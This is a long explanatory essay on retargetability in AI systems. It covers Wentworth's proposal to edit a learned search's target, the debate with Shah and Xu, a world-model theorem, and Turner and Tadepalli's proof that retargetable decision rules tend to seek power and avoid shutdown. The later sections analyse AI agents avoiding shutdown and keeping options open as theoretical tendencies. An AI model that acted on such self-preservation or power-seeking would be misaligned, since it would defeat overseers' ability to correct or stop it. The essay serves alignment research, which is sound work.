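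| Mouse with a hundred tables | Fails | Has a goal | Agent only together with its programmers |
| Laptop switched from routes to chess | Fails, unless the programs share a search routine | Depends on the program running | Depends on the program running |
| Heat-seeking missile | Fails | Has a goal | Agent only together with its designers |
| Creature made of reflexes | Fails | Has a goal | Agent only together with the evolution that shaped it |

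Kenton and colleagues doubt that redirection can show which part of a system makes the decisions, because changing almost any variable changes the outcome. This objection is fair if any change of outcome counts as redirection. It is weaker if the system must reach the new target as reliably as it reached the old one, since most changes would just make the system perform worse. Even then, a successful edit shows where the target is stored, but the decisions may happen elsewhere.

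The ability to adapt when actions have new effects is separate from the ability to accept new targets. The thermostat accepts a new target but can't adapt if a cooler replaces its heater. A heat-seeking drone that keeps learning from practice could adapt but be hard to retarget. If someone crossed its rudder wires, it would steer badly for a while and then relearn how to reach the heat, so it would count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its heat sensor also supplies the score it learns from, a small edit might at most reverse the score and send the drone towards the cold. Making it chase radar signals would require a new sensor.

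Only the thermostat passes the retargetability test outright, although other systems in the table are more capable. Like the square-root program and the robot that moves a vase, it has one part that sets the target and other parts that would work just as well with a different setting. The test detects goals that are stored separately from the competence used to pursue them. A system that fails may have its target built into its competence, as the missile does, or it may have a separate goal that nobody has found the right way to edit. An engineer can determine which is true of the missile by looking at its design, but there are no equivalent drawings for a trained network.

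## Changing the target of a learned search

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that highly capable trained networks will contain a general-purpose search, with a place that holds its target. His argument gives researchers a reason to look for it even if they don't know how a network is laid out. In 2022 he proposed making AI systems safe by finding that place and changing the target.

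### A search that accepts many targets

In *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition covers only planning. Gathering information, carrying out a plan and noticing that the plan has failed are separate abilities.

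Wentworth wrote this definition after finding that his critics took "search" to mean producing a great many complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which is far too slow for most problems. People plan a trip to the supermarket differently, ruling out most possible trips without considering them. Someone with a full calendar and a dozen shops nearby looks for a free hour first, because free hours are scarce, and then picks a shop close to where they will be. If they are buying frozen food, they choose an hour just before they go home.

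A search of this kind can also call itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program might look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. These are route problems too, so the same procedure can solve them with different endpoints. This works only if the endpoints are inputs, because a procedure with Seattle built into every step couldn't find a route to Sacramento.

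Efficient search needs heuristics, though, and a heuristic that works for one problem is often useless for another. Straight-line distance helps with choosing roads, for example, but not with moderating an online debate. Wentworth's main answer is that a search can generate its own heuristics by ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version and using that solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, a search can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough estimate of how far away the destination is, whichever square that is.

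He also thinks that many heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. People with little time should start by finding a free slot, whether they are planning a holiday or a haircut. If a single doorway joins the two halves of a maze, heading for it helps with reaching cheese anywhere in the other half. Heuristics like these would still work if the target changed.

### Why training might produce one

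Wentworth's case for expecting such a search starts from an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself runs an optimisation process. A network that has to handle many different problems could learn a separate solution to each, or one procedure that finds solutions. The single procedure is more compact, and training tends to favour compactness because it leaves more of the network's weights free to take any value.

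Suppose, for illustration, that each weight a solution relies on must fall within a particular tenth of its range. A solution that relies on 10 weights then takes up one part in 10¹⁰ of all possible settings, and one that relies on 20 weights takes up one part in 10²⁰. If both perform equally well, training is far more likely to find the 10-weight solution.

This favours general procedures, but it doesn't explain why the target should be a separate input. A network trained for a single goal could have a search with that goal built in. Wentworth's answer is the recursion, because even a system with one final goal benefits from running the same search on many subproblems, and it can do so if the search accepts different targets.

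*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, accepts much of this reasoning but doubts that it applies to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A program that searches for good chess moves can be much shorter than a book of openings, but it takes more computation to run. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before producing its next piece of text. The layers also have separate weights, so the network must learn a subroutine again for each depth at which it uses it. This removes some of the saving that made recursion attractive.

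Language models can get around part of this limit by writing out intermediate steps, since the whole network runs again for each new piece of text. The search would then be spread over the text as well as the activations, so editing one activation might not change its target.

### "Just Retarget the Search"

Wentworth proposed "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He noted that many alignment schemes would work better with good interpretability tools, which help people work out what a network's internal parts do. He argued that if the tools were good enough, engineers could skip the complicated schemes and edit the AI's target directly.

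The proposal assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search. It also assumes some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds learning about the same world will form much the same concepts. The AI would then have a concept of something we want it to aim at, such as human values or its user's intentions.

Given these assumptions, engineers would:

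1. find the AI's internal concept of the thing they want as its target;
2. find the search process;
3. set the search's target input to that concept.

All of this is easy in the program that steers a mouse to a stored column and row. The concept is a square's address, the search is the rule for heading there, and the edit replaces one address with another. In a trained network, engineers would have to discover what form the concepts take, where the search is, and how it reads its target.

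Wentworth thinks engineers will probably have to compose the target out of the AI's concepts, because no single concept will be exactly right. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express this way than "human values". He also expects that engineers will have to repeat the edit during training, starting when the search is only partly formed. Otherwise, the AI may become capable while it still has the wrong target.

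If everything worked, the proposal would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because it would no longer matter which target training produced. People would still have to choose the right target, a problem researchers call outer alignment. Wentworth would not want to try the basic version on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He likes that the proposal removes one hard part of the alignment problem entirely, whereas other schemes tend to move the hard part somewhere less visible.

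He also offers some consolation if his assumptions fail. Without natural abstractions, many rival schemes would fail too, and a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second point depends on whether a system needs such a search to be dangerous. A heat-seeking missile is dangerous without one, although the people worried about AI mostly have in mind systems that could find new ways around attempts to stop them.

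### A new target with an old table

Even if the search has a separate target, changing it may not be enough. Suppose a mouse is in an open room of 5 by 5 squares, each written as (column, row), counting from zero. The mouse starts in the lower left corner, (0,0), and can move one square up, down, left or right at a time. Its target is the upper right corner, (4,4), and a tester changes this to the upper left corner, (0,4).

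The program plans its route with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding paths. For each square n that it has found a way to reach, it calculates a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach the square, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the number remaining. The program examines the square with the lowest score, adds that square's neighbours to its list and repeats this until it examines the target. If squares are tied, it picks the one with the lowest h, then the one furthest to the right.

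One version of the program calculates h from the target's coordinates by adding the difference in columns to the difference in rows, which gives the distance to the target if there are no walls. After the tester changes the target to (0,4), the square above the start scores 1 + 3 = 4 and the square to its right scores 1 + 5 = 6. The program goes straight up the first column and examines only 5 squares, including the start and the target.

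Another version has the same search and the same separate record of its target, but it looks up h in a stored table of distances to (4,4). The table would have saved some arithmetic as long as the target never changed. After the edit, the squares above and to the right of the start both score 1 + 7 = 8. Every other square in the room also scores 8, because each step away from the start brings the mouse one step closer to the old target. The program therefore uses its rule for ties. It goes to the old target first, then works back through the rest of the room and examines (0,4) only after all 24 other squares. If the rule had broken ties in favour of squares further to the left, the program would by luck have found the new target after 5 squares.

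The program with the old table still finds a shortest route, and not only in an open room. A* finds a shortest route as long as its estimates never exceed the true distance left and never change by more than one between neighbouring squares. Some entries in the old table are too high for the new target, but subtracting 4 (the distance between the two corners) from every entry would fix that without changing the order in which the program examines squares. The old table therefore makes the program do extra work but doesn't make its answer wrong.

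A limit on effort can turn this waste into failure. If the program may examine only 10 squares, either version can reach the old target, which takes 9. The version that calculates its estimates can also reach the new target, but the version with the table hits the limit first. A tester who saw only this failure might conclude that the program has no separate target, even though it has one exactly where the tester made the edit. To make the program search as well as it did before, the tester would also have to change 20 of the 25 entries in the table. The five in the middle column can stay because that column is equally far from both corners.

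### How much of the work depends on the target?

Rohin Shah, who proposed the test with reversed tic-tac-toe, raised this kind of difficulty in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He agreed that Wentworth's proposal was worth treating as a baseline, but he doubted that the AI systems we care about would work by retargetable search. He argued that this was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and that we know too little about intelligence to be confident of it.

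He also argued that training selects strongly for efficiency. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but most of the work is deciding which plans to consider. Changing how the model chooses among those plans needn't change which ones it considers.

Suppose a mouse's program proposes ten routes, all ending in the upper right corner or next to it, and chooses the one that ends closest to its target. If a tester changes the target to the upper left corner, the program will choose a route that ends at (3,4), three squares short. The part that compares routes uses the new target correctly, but the part that proposes them still produces only routes that end at or near the old one.

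Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be treating search as guessing and checking, when even A* relies on heuristics. Shah said he had A* in mind all along. He argued that retargeting an A* search requires changing the heuristic as well as the goal, as with the program that has a stored table, and he expected heuristics to become more specialised as systems became more powerful. Wentworth answered that relaxing constraints generates a new heuristic for each goal, as in the program that calculates its estimates, and that many other heuristics don't depend on the goal.

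Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection using Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for judging which moves are likely to win. If its goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever has, neither those heuristics nor its tables of solved endgames would help. (Taken literally, this goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. Keeping as many pawns as possible to the end would be a better example.) The program would still search correctly, but someone would have to develop new heuristics, probably through a separate learning process.

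Xu expects specialised heuristics to multiply a system's speed, so that general methods can't compete. He compares sorting a list by random shuffling with quicksort. For ten different items, shuffling takes about 3.6 million attempts on average, while quicksort takes about 24 comparisons. But quicksort is retargetable. If you reverse the rule for comparing two items, it sorts from largest to smallest just as quickly, and it can sort names as easily as numbers. Its speed comes from features shared by all sorting problems, as Wentworth says of good heuristics. Stockfish supports Xu's view better, because judging who is likely to win is specific to one goal.

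Another commenter thought that specialisation mattered less for the systems people fear most, since those would have to handle tasks far from their training. Xu agreed that these systems would be general, but not that they would be equally good at everything. People, for example, can pursue many different goals but are much better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. Similarly, an AI redirected towards human values might pursue them less effectively than its unedited rivals pursued their own goals. The commenter accepted this but expected the edited systems to do well enough, especially if engineers could edit all the relevant ones.

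They disagree partly about how much competence has to survive the edit. For Wentworth's proposal, that depends on what the AI has to compete with. The edit can help test whether the system contains a separate target even if the redirected system is slower, provided the tester can show that outdated heuristics cause the slowdown. In the grid, the tester could show this by replacing the table.

Shah also raised the more practical objection that retargeting needs better interpretability tools than some of the complicated schemes do. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and one of them could use a crude tool to point out that its opponent seems to be thinking about making pathogens. Such a tool doesn't help with retargeting, because engineers have to find both the search and the concept before they can connect them.

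### Subgoals, final goals and the human case

Shah described two possible systems to find out what Wentworth had in mind. In the first, the whole AI is a single A* search with one goal. Shah saw no reason for training to keep this search general, since shortcuts specific to that goal would make it faster. In the second, a larger system works out useful subgoals and passes them to a search routine. The routine would accept new targets, but the system's overall aims would depend on whatever chose the subgoals.

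Wentworth said his picture was roughly the second, except that the search would generate many of the subgoals by calling itself. The edit should therefore change the target of only the outermost call and leave the system free to set subgoals in pursuit of that new target.

In a route planner that breaks a journey into smaller searches, the effect of changing a destination depends on which search you change. Suppose the outermost call has Seattle as its destination, and one of the calls inside it has Sacramento. If you change Sacramento to Las Vegas, the program will plan a route to Las Vegas competently, then probably drop it because it is a long way round to Seattle. The traveller will still end up in Seattle. If you change Seattle to Denver, the whole journey changes, including the intermediate stops, and the traveller ends up in Denver.

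A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal for the sake of another goal. *terminal vs instrumental*, a short reference page, gives the examples of eating chocolate, which people may simply enjoy, and getting into a car, which they usually do to go somewhere. A system can accept almost any subgoal and still have a final goal that is hard to find or replace.

The disagreement about people centres on this distinction. Shah expected that we could not easily retarget an adult human, even if we fully understood the brain and could edit it. Wentworth expected that we basically could, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. He pointed to a colleague whose job had included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books shipped abroad by Christmas. People can work out how to do tasks like these, so some part of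 them must be able to search for plans towards many different targets.

But the colleague had reasons to ship the books. Perhaps he wanted to keep his job or cared about the readers. If his employer had asked him to throw them into the sea, he would have wanted to know why. His versatility is good evidence that people accept new subgoals, but it doesn't show that the brain keeps a final goal in one place, where an edit could replace it. Shah replied that something in a person decides what to point the search at, and asked whether Wentworth meant to replace that part with a fixed concept. If this would leave the system just as capable, Shah asked, why wouldn't training have done it already, using the concept of reward?

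Wentworth again pointed to the outermost call. Shah granted that a trained system might be built that way, and that he had no strong reason to expect retargeting to fail if it was. But he still expected real systems to be more closely fitted to their training, with search playing a smaller part, and he wasn't sure where the concepts would be.

Wentworth admitted that most people rarely use their general search and mostly rely on stored habits. Someone whose search was fixed on one target would pursue it single-mindedly, and ordinary people don't behave that way. It is therefore doubtful that an ordinary adult has an outermost call at all. A woman who takes up running to lose weight may come to love it and keep running after she has lost the weight. If her aims support and replace one another like this, editing one of them might change her life a little without giving her a new final goal.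 Wentworth's edit might work by installing something that wasn't there before, in which case its success would not be evidence of what she wanted previously.

The same question applies to language models. In 2024, OpenAI began releasing its o-series models, which reason at length before answering. Another participant in the debate later argued that such systems would be easy to retarget by changing the prompt. Shah agreed, but didn't think this showed that the systems had the kind of explicitly represented goal that Wentworth's proposal needs. He seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform society would have one. He said that if changing the prompt kept working all the way to superintelligence, alignment would turn out not to have been a problem.

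Wentworth and David Lorell later pointed out another difference between subgoals and final goals. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), they imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person wouldn't care if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But if they have to buy cocoa first, they will avoid breaking the eggs on the way out, because they still need the eggs for the cake. The subgoal of getting cocoa has unstated limits, set by everything else the cake requires.

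An edit that made "get cocoa" the final goal would remove those limits. The description of the target would be the same, and the system might find cocoa just as well, but it would no longer have any reason to spare the eggs. How a system behaves when a target is only a subgoal is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave if engineers put the same target in the outermost call.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

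A proof by Richens and colleagues (2025) supports part of Wentworth's picture. *General agents contain world models* shows that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The agent is a policy that chooses actions based on its observations and a goal it is given. It may make mistakes, but its chance of success must be close enough to the best possible for every goal in a large set. Each goal is simple, such as bringing the environment into a certain state, but the agent may have to achieve several in sequence.

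The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent goals and observing what it does. In a simplified version, a mouse on ice slips on a quarter of its moves. It must press one of two buttons and then make 100 moves. If it presses the left button, it wins if it slips at most k times; if it presses the right button, it wins if it slips more than k times. A mouse that chooses the button more likely to win will press the right button when k is 10 and the left button when k is 40, switching at about 25. An observer who knows nothing about the ice can find this switching point by varying k, and infer from it that the chance of slipping is about a quarter.

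If an agent can achieve all goals of depth n, where depth measures how far ahead a goal requires it to plan, the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so making the goals four times as deep halves the error. The original proof assumed that the agent can observe its whole environment and always acts the same way in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

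Knowledge of the ice is useful whatever the mouse is trying to reach, so the theorem gives some support to Wentworth's claim that much of a general agent's competence doesn't depend on its target. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a search, because "contain" here means only that the information can be worked out from the agent's choices. A table listing the best action for every combination of situation and goal would contain a world model in this sense without doing any planning.

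The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a stored goal. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with planning, which combines a world model and a goal to produce a policy, and with inferring a goal from behaviour. As the critics of the behavioural definition pointed out, that inference requires assumptions as well as a policy, and here the assumption is a world model. Their proof starts from a policy and the goals it was given, and recovers the world model. The experimenter supplies the goal every time, so the agent needn't have one of its own. The theorem may not cover an agent trained for a single goal, which is the case where Shah expected shortcuts tied to the goal.

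### Finding the concept to aim at

The theorem also doesn't specify what form the world model takes, which is a problem because Wentworth's proposal requires engineers to write a target in the network's own concepts. His later work has mostly been about this problem. In *The Plan* (2023), he considers making the edit with a technique like ROME, which changes particular facts in a language model through small adjustments to its weights. He expects this to be unreliable. Researchers tend to assume that a convenient part of a network, such as a single neuron, stands for one concept, and then find that it responds to several unrelated things. He thinks they need a way to discover which units the network uses and a precise way to state the human concept they want to match.

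The target we install needn't match our own perfectly. If it scores every possible outcome within ε of the score we would give, the outcome that the search picks can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, by our standards. The worst case is that the installed target underrates the best outcome by ε and overrates the chosen one by ε. With scores out of 100 and errors of at most 1, we would lose no more than 2 points. The danger comes from a target that is nearly right in most situations and badly wrong in a few. In an example Wentworth uses, Soviet planners judge a nail factory by the number of nails it makes. That number was a reasonable measure until the factory tried hard to increase it, by turning out huge numbers of tiny, useless nails.

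This makes the first step of his proposal, finding the right concept, harder than it sounds. Checking that a concept matches ours on ordinary examples isn't enough, because a capable search will look for outcomes that score unusually well, and the concept may not match ours on those.

Retargeting was still part of Wentworth's plan at the end of December 2025. His 2025 update to *The Plan* describes the main task as understanding natural abstraction, which it illustrates with a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that small uncertainties about their motion soon grow until the details are useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful, so any mind that wants to predict the gas has reason to use those quantities. Wentworth reports some progress on why the physical world favours certain concepts. He calls the question of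 how networks represent them "much more wide open".

A gas is also an easier case than the targets he has in mind. One commenter on the update argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so that an AI with a different kind of mind would not find them natural. The commenter suggested aiming the AI at an indirect description instead, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But an AI probably wouldn't form this concept without being taught it, and even if it had both the concept and a retargetable search, the commenter found it hard to imagine how anyone would point the search at the concept.

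## The theorem that retargetable decision rules tend to seek power

Wentworth hoped to use retargetability to make AI systems safe, but it also appears in an argument that many AI systems will be dangerous. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments where an agent can be destroyed or shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. But even very good trained policies rarely collect as much reward as possible, so two of the paper's five authors looked for a theorem that didn't depend on optimality.

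In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with parametric retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable in this sense if permuting its inputs, such as rewards, switches which outcomes it favours. In a post of the same title about the paper, Turner says retargetability was also the mechanism behind the earlier result, and calls the focus on optimal policies a red herring for alignment.

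### Three endings for Pac-Man

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. Turner and Tadepalli reduce the game to one choice. If Pac-Man goes left, he runs into a ghost and dies. If he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple.

Suppose an agent assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes and picks the one with the highest. There are six ways to assign them:

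| Death | Cherry | Apple | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The agent chooses death under two assignments and survival under four. In either of the first two rows, swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes the agent pick the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes the agent pick the apple. Each assignment that leads to death therefore yields two that lead to survival, and all four of these are different. Any three distinct utilities, such as 7, 3 and −20, would give the same count.

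### The definitions and the proof

Turner and Tadepalli write a decision rule as a function f(X | θ), the probability that the rule brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. Here θ is the list of three utilities. The set A contains only death, and the set B contains the cherry and the apple. The rule favours B at θ if f(B | θ) is greater than f(A | θ).

A permutation φ rearranges the entries of θ, and φ·θ is the result. The orbit of θ is the set of all such rearrangements. The table above lists the orbit of (10, 5, 0). If some entries are equal, the orbit is smaller. For example, the orbit of (10, 0, 0) has only three members, one favouring death and two favouring survival.

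A rule is *simply retargetable* from A to B (definition 3.3 in the paper) if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ:

f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) implies f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ)

For the agent that picks the highest utility, φ can be the swap between death and the cherry. The property is one-way because the same φ has to work for every θ that favours A. To retarget the agent from survival back to death, a single permutation would have to give death the highest utility both when the cherry had it and when the apple did. No permutation can do that, because it would have to move two entries into the same place.

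If a rule is simply retargetable from A to B, at least as many versions in each orbit favour B as favour A, because φ turns every version that favours A into a different version that favours B. To get the two-to-one ratio in the Pac-Man table, we need more than one permutation. A rule is *multiply retargetable* (definition 3.5) if, for each θ, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every version θᴬ in the orbit that favours A:

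1. each φᵢ·θᴬ favours B;
2. each φᵢ·θᴬ is a parameter the rule is allowed to have;
3. two different permutations never produce the same result, even if they start from different versions that favour A.

Theorem 3.6 then states that in every orbit, at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A. The proof is short. Let S be the set of versions in an orbit that favour A. Applying φ₁ to all of them gives a copy of S, which we can write φ₁·S. The copy has as many members as S, since any rearrangement can be undone. By the first two conditions, every member of the copy is an allowed parameter that favours B. The other permutations give more copies, n in all, and by the third condition the copies don't overlap. So:

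number favouring B ≥ |φ₁·S| + … + |φₙ·S| = n × |S|

In the Pac-Man table, S is the two death rows, the first copy is the two cherry rows, and the second copy is the two apple rows.

The theorem fails without the third condition, as a contrived rule in an appendix to the paper shows. The rule's parameter is an ordering of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. It favours death for 1-3-2, 2-1-3 and 3-2-1, and survival for the other three orderings. Swapping the first number with either the second or the third turns each death ordering into a survival ordering, so both swaps satisfy the first two conditions. But they produce the same three survival orderings, so only half of the orbit favours survival, not two thirds.

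Turner and Tadepalli prove all of this in full. They also show that for at least n/(n + 1) of the versions in each orbit, the rule is at least as likely to choose B as A. "Most" in these results means most versions in an orbit, each counted equally. Turner and colleagues had already pointed out in discussing the earlier theorem that people are more likely to specify some versions than others, since designers usually try to choose a good reward function.

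### Rules that pass and a rule that fails

The theorem covers some rules that barely resemble agents, because a rule can count as retargetable from A to B even if changing its parameter never changes what it does. One such rule ignores the utilities and picks each of the three endings with equal probability, so it chooses survival two thirds of the time, whatever θ is. It meets the definition trivially because no version of θ makes it favour death. A rule that always picks the cherry meets it for the same reason.

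Another rule takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. The orbit of each number is all six numbers. Swapping 1 with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 gives five permutations with five different results, so n is 5. Five of the six parameters favour survival, although the number has nothing to do with how good any outcome is.

The stubborn rule always picks death, however you permute its parameter, so it is not retargetable from death to survival and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

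Turner and Tadepalli also prove a general result for rules that choose based only on the outcomes' expected utilities (how good each outcome is on average when chance is involved). The outcomes' labels don't affect such a rule's choices. If it picks death with probability 0.9 and you swap the utilities of death and the cherry, it will pick the cherry with probability 0.9.

This is enough to show that n is 2 for any such rule in the Pac-Man example. Suppose the rule is more likely to choose death than the two fruits combined. The first swap gives death's high probability to the cherry, so the rule then favours survival. The second swap does the same with the apple. The two swaps also give different results, because the cherry is more likely than the apple after the first and less likely after the second.

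The agent that picks the highest utility is one member of this family. An agent that picks the *lowest* is another, and it also survives under four of the six assignments, because death has the lowest utility in only two of them. This agent picks the worst outcome available, so its tendency to survive doesn't come from making good decisions.

A third member chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, it chooses death 99.3% of the time if death is worth 10, and less than 1% of the time otherwise. Satisficers, which accept any outcome that is good enough, also belong to the family. A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives under the two assignments that give death a utility of 0. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits both qualify, so it is equally likely to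 live or die. No assignment makes it favour death, so the theorem holds, but its tendency to survive is weaker than the maximiser's.

### How a larger set of outcomes becomes power

Theorem 3.6 is about two sets of outcomes and doesn't mention power. The connection to power comes from how the game is arranged. Pac-Man can reach the cherry and the apple only by staying alive, so a rule that tends to choose one of them also tends to stay alive. If the game had one fruit on the right and two ghosts on the left, and death by each ghost counted as a separate outcome, then by the same argument most assignments would favour death.

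Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it for a state s, which could be a position in a game, by averaging over many reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards under R. A reward's value is multiplied by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step the agent has to wait. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

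For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If Pac-Man is dead and stays dead, he keeps getting the same reward, which is 1/2 on average, so his power is 1/2. If he is alive and can move to either of two final states, he can choose the better one. The higher of two such numbers averages 2/3, so his power is 2/3. With a thousand final states to choose from, his power would be 1000/1001.

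The earlier paper used this to reason about shutdown. If an agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited time, all that matters is where it eventually settles. When it could settle in several places, most reward functions favour settling somewhere other than any particular one of them. The agent can never leave a shutdown state, so it must avoid shutdown to settle anywhere else. In a small example with one shutdown state and three other places to stay, the earlier theorem implied that at least half of each orbit favours avoiding shutdown. The 2022 version raises this to at least three quarters. Turner and Tadepalli add that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

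An option can offer more power and still be chosen less often. Turner and colleagues note that in some environments, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Suppose a long road leads to three towns and a short road leads to two of the same towns, with rewards only in the towns. The long road offers more power, but an agent with even a slight preference for arriving early will take the short road unless its favourite is the town that only the long road reaches, which is true for only a third of the possible rankings.

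### Leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to move from one-off choices to the behaviour of trained agents, and their argument gradually becomes less rigorous. In the game, the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. It is notoriously hard for reinforcement learning because rewards are rare.

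The first example is the player's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. Let A be "down" and B the other four moves. A rule that picks the move with the highest immediate reward is retargetable with n = 4, because you can swap the reward for "down" with that of any other move. At least four fifths of each orbit therefore favours a move other than "down".

The same holds for an agent that has to learn the rewards by trial and error. On each trial, it makes the move that looks best so far, except that with probability ε it tries one of the other four at random. After T trials, the chance that it has never tried the best move is at most (1 − ε/4)ᵀ. With ε = 0.1 and 100 trials, this is about 8%, so the agent usually finds the best move. When someone swaps the rewards, it learns a different move. Here the training procedure, which turns rewards into a policy, is retargetable,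 and any tendency to seek power belongs to the resulting policy.

But counting moves can be misleading. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder. A rule that responds to rewards for moves will usually choose one of the four other moves, all of which lead to death. A rule that responds to rewards for later outcomes will usually climb down, because most of those outcomes lie beyond the ladder. Whether a retargetable rule tends to keep its options open therefore depends on whether the rewards being permuted are for moves or for later outcomes.

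Turner and Tadepalli then consider rewards for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, because the screen can show other rooms and more combinations of points and items. They don't count the screens, but if a thousand times as many were possible after leaving as without leaving, a planner that always reached the highest-reward screen would leave the room for at least 1,000 out of every 1,001 versions of a reward function, apart from ties. The main text gives this argument semi-formally, and an appendix gives the proof, which also covers players who leave and come back and might then see a screen that was possible without leaving.

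A rule that picks a final screen at random and then takes the player there also tends to leave the room, whereas pressing buttons at random might never get the player out.

The next step uses rewards with only four numbers, one for each kind of item, because real designers don't set a separate reward for every possible screen. The player can finish with a key or with nothing if it stays in the first room, and with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet if it leaves. Suppose the key is worth 3 and the other items are worth −1, −2 and −3. The best result is then to finish with only a key, so the player can stay. Of the 24 ways to arrange these values, 6 give the 3 to the key and 18 give it to another item, which the player has to leave to get. This is the same three-to-one ratio derived in the appendix for a perfect planner.

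### Why DQN is not retargetable here

A perfect planner can reach any screen the game allows, but a training procedure has to discover what is possible. DQN, a method DeepMind published in 2015 for learning Atari games, is bad at this. In earlier experiments by other researchers, the basic version of DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key, which the player needs to open a door and leave the room.

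If only items give rewards and DQN never obtains an item, every reward it receives in training is zero. Rearranging the items' values doesn't change these rewards, so DQN learns the same behaviour and stays in the first room. It is not retargetable away from that room, for much the same reason that the stubborn rule is not retargetable away from death.

Now suppose a better method can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. Turner and Tadepalli give each item a different positive value. This rules out the case where all the values are equal, since rearranging equal values changes nothing. They argue that if the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values will make the method train an agent that goes for the sword. (They also list a sword and a key together as a possible result of leaving. A perfect planner would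 always prefer that to a key alone, so it would leave even before the swap. Their argument applies to a method that settles for the more valuable of the two items.)

GO-EXPLORE, a later method that can solve the game, remembers how to get back to places it has reached and explores further from there. Turner and Tadepalli think it would probably explore well even if the only rewards were for items, which would make it more retargetable than DQN. They didn't test this by training GO-EXPLORE with rearranged rewards.

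### From the game to advanced AI

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the pattern is general, and that more impressive training methods and planners will tend to be more retargetable, because a useful method should be able to train an agent for many different tasks. Almost any method can teach an agent to stay where it starts if staying is rewarded. Only a very good method can teach the agent to reach the end of the game if the reward is moved there, and most methods in use when they wrote could not have done so.

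They apply the same reasoning to real-world AI systems. They argue that the agents of the time were safe to train partly because those agents couldn't carry out complicated plans, such as preventing people from switching them off. A method that could train agents to carry out such plans would be retargetable towards outcomes that require them. They conclude that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning would tend to produce agents that seek power, but they present this as something their results suggest, not as a theorem. Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, question how much we can learn from theorems of this kind about the risk from AI.

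Turner and Tadepalli list some cases in which their results would not apply or would not be worrying. An AI might share human interests, its decisions might not be retargetable, or they might be retargetable only between immediate actions. Turner and Tadepalli also didn't see how to apply theorem 3.6 to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

Their most speculative suggestion is that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals that it represents internally, and that different training rewards would produce different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. The theorem doesn't depend on this, because it counts which outcomes a procedure favours under different parameters and makes no assumption about how the procedure arrives at them.

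## What the power-seeking theorem says about a trained system's goals

Flint uses the word "retargetable" for a different property than Turner and Tadepalli do. Flint's test involves changing something inside a finished system, whereas Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is about permuting the inputs to a decision rule or training procedure, such as the rewards, which lie outside the trained network.

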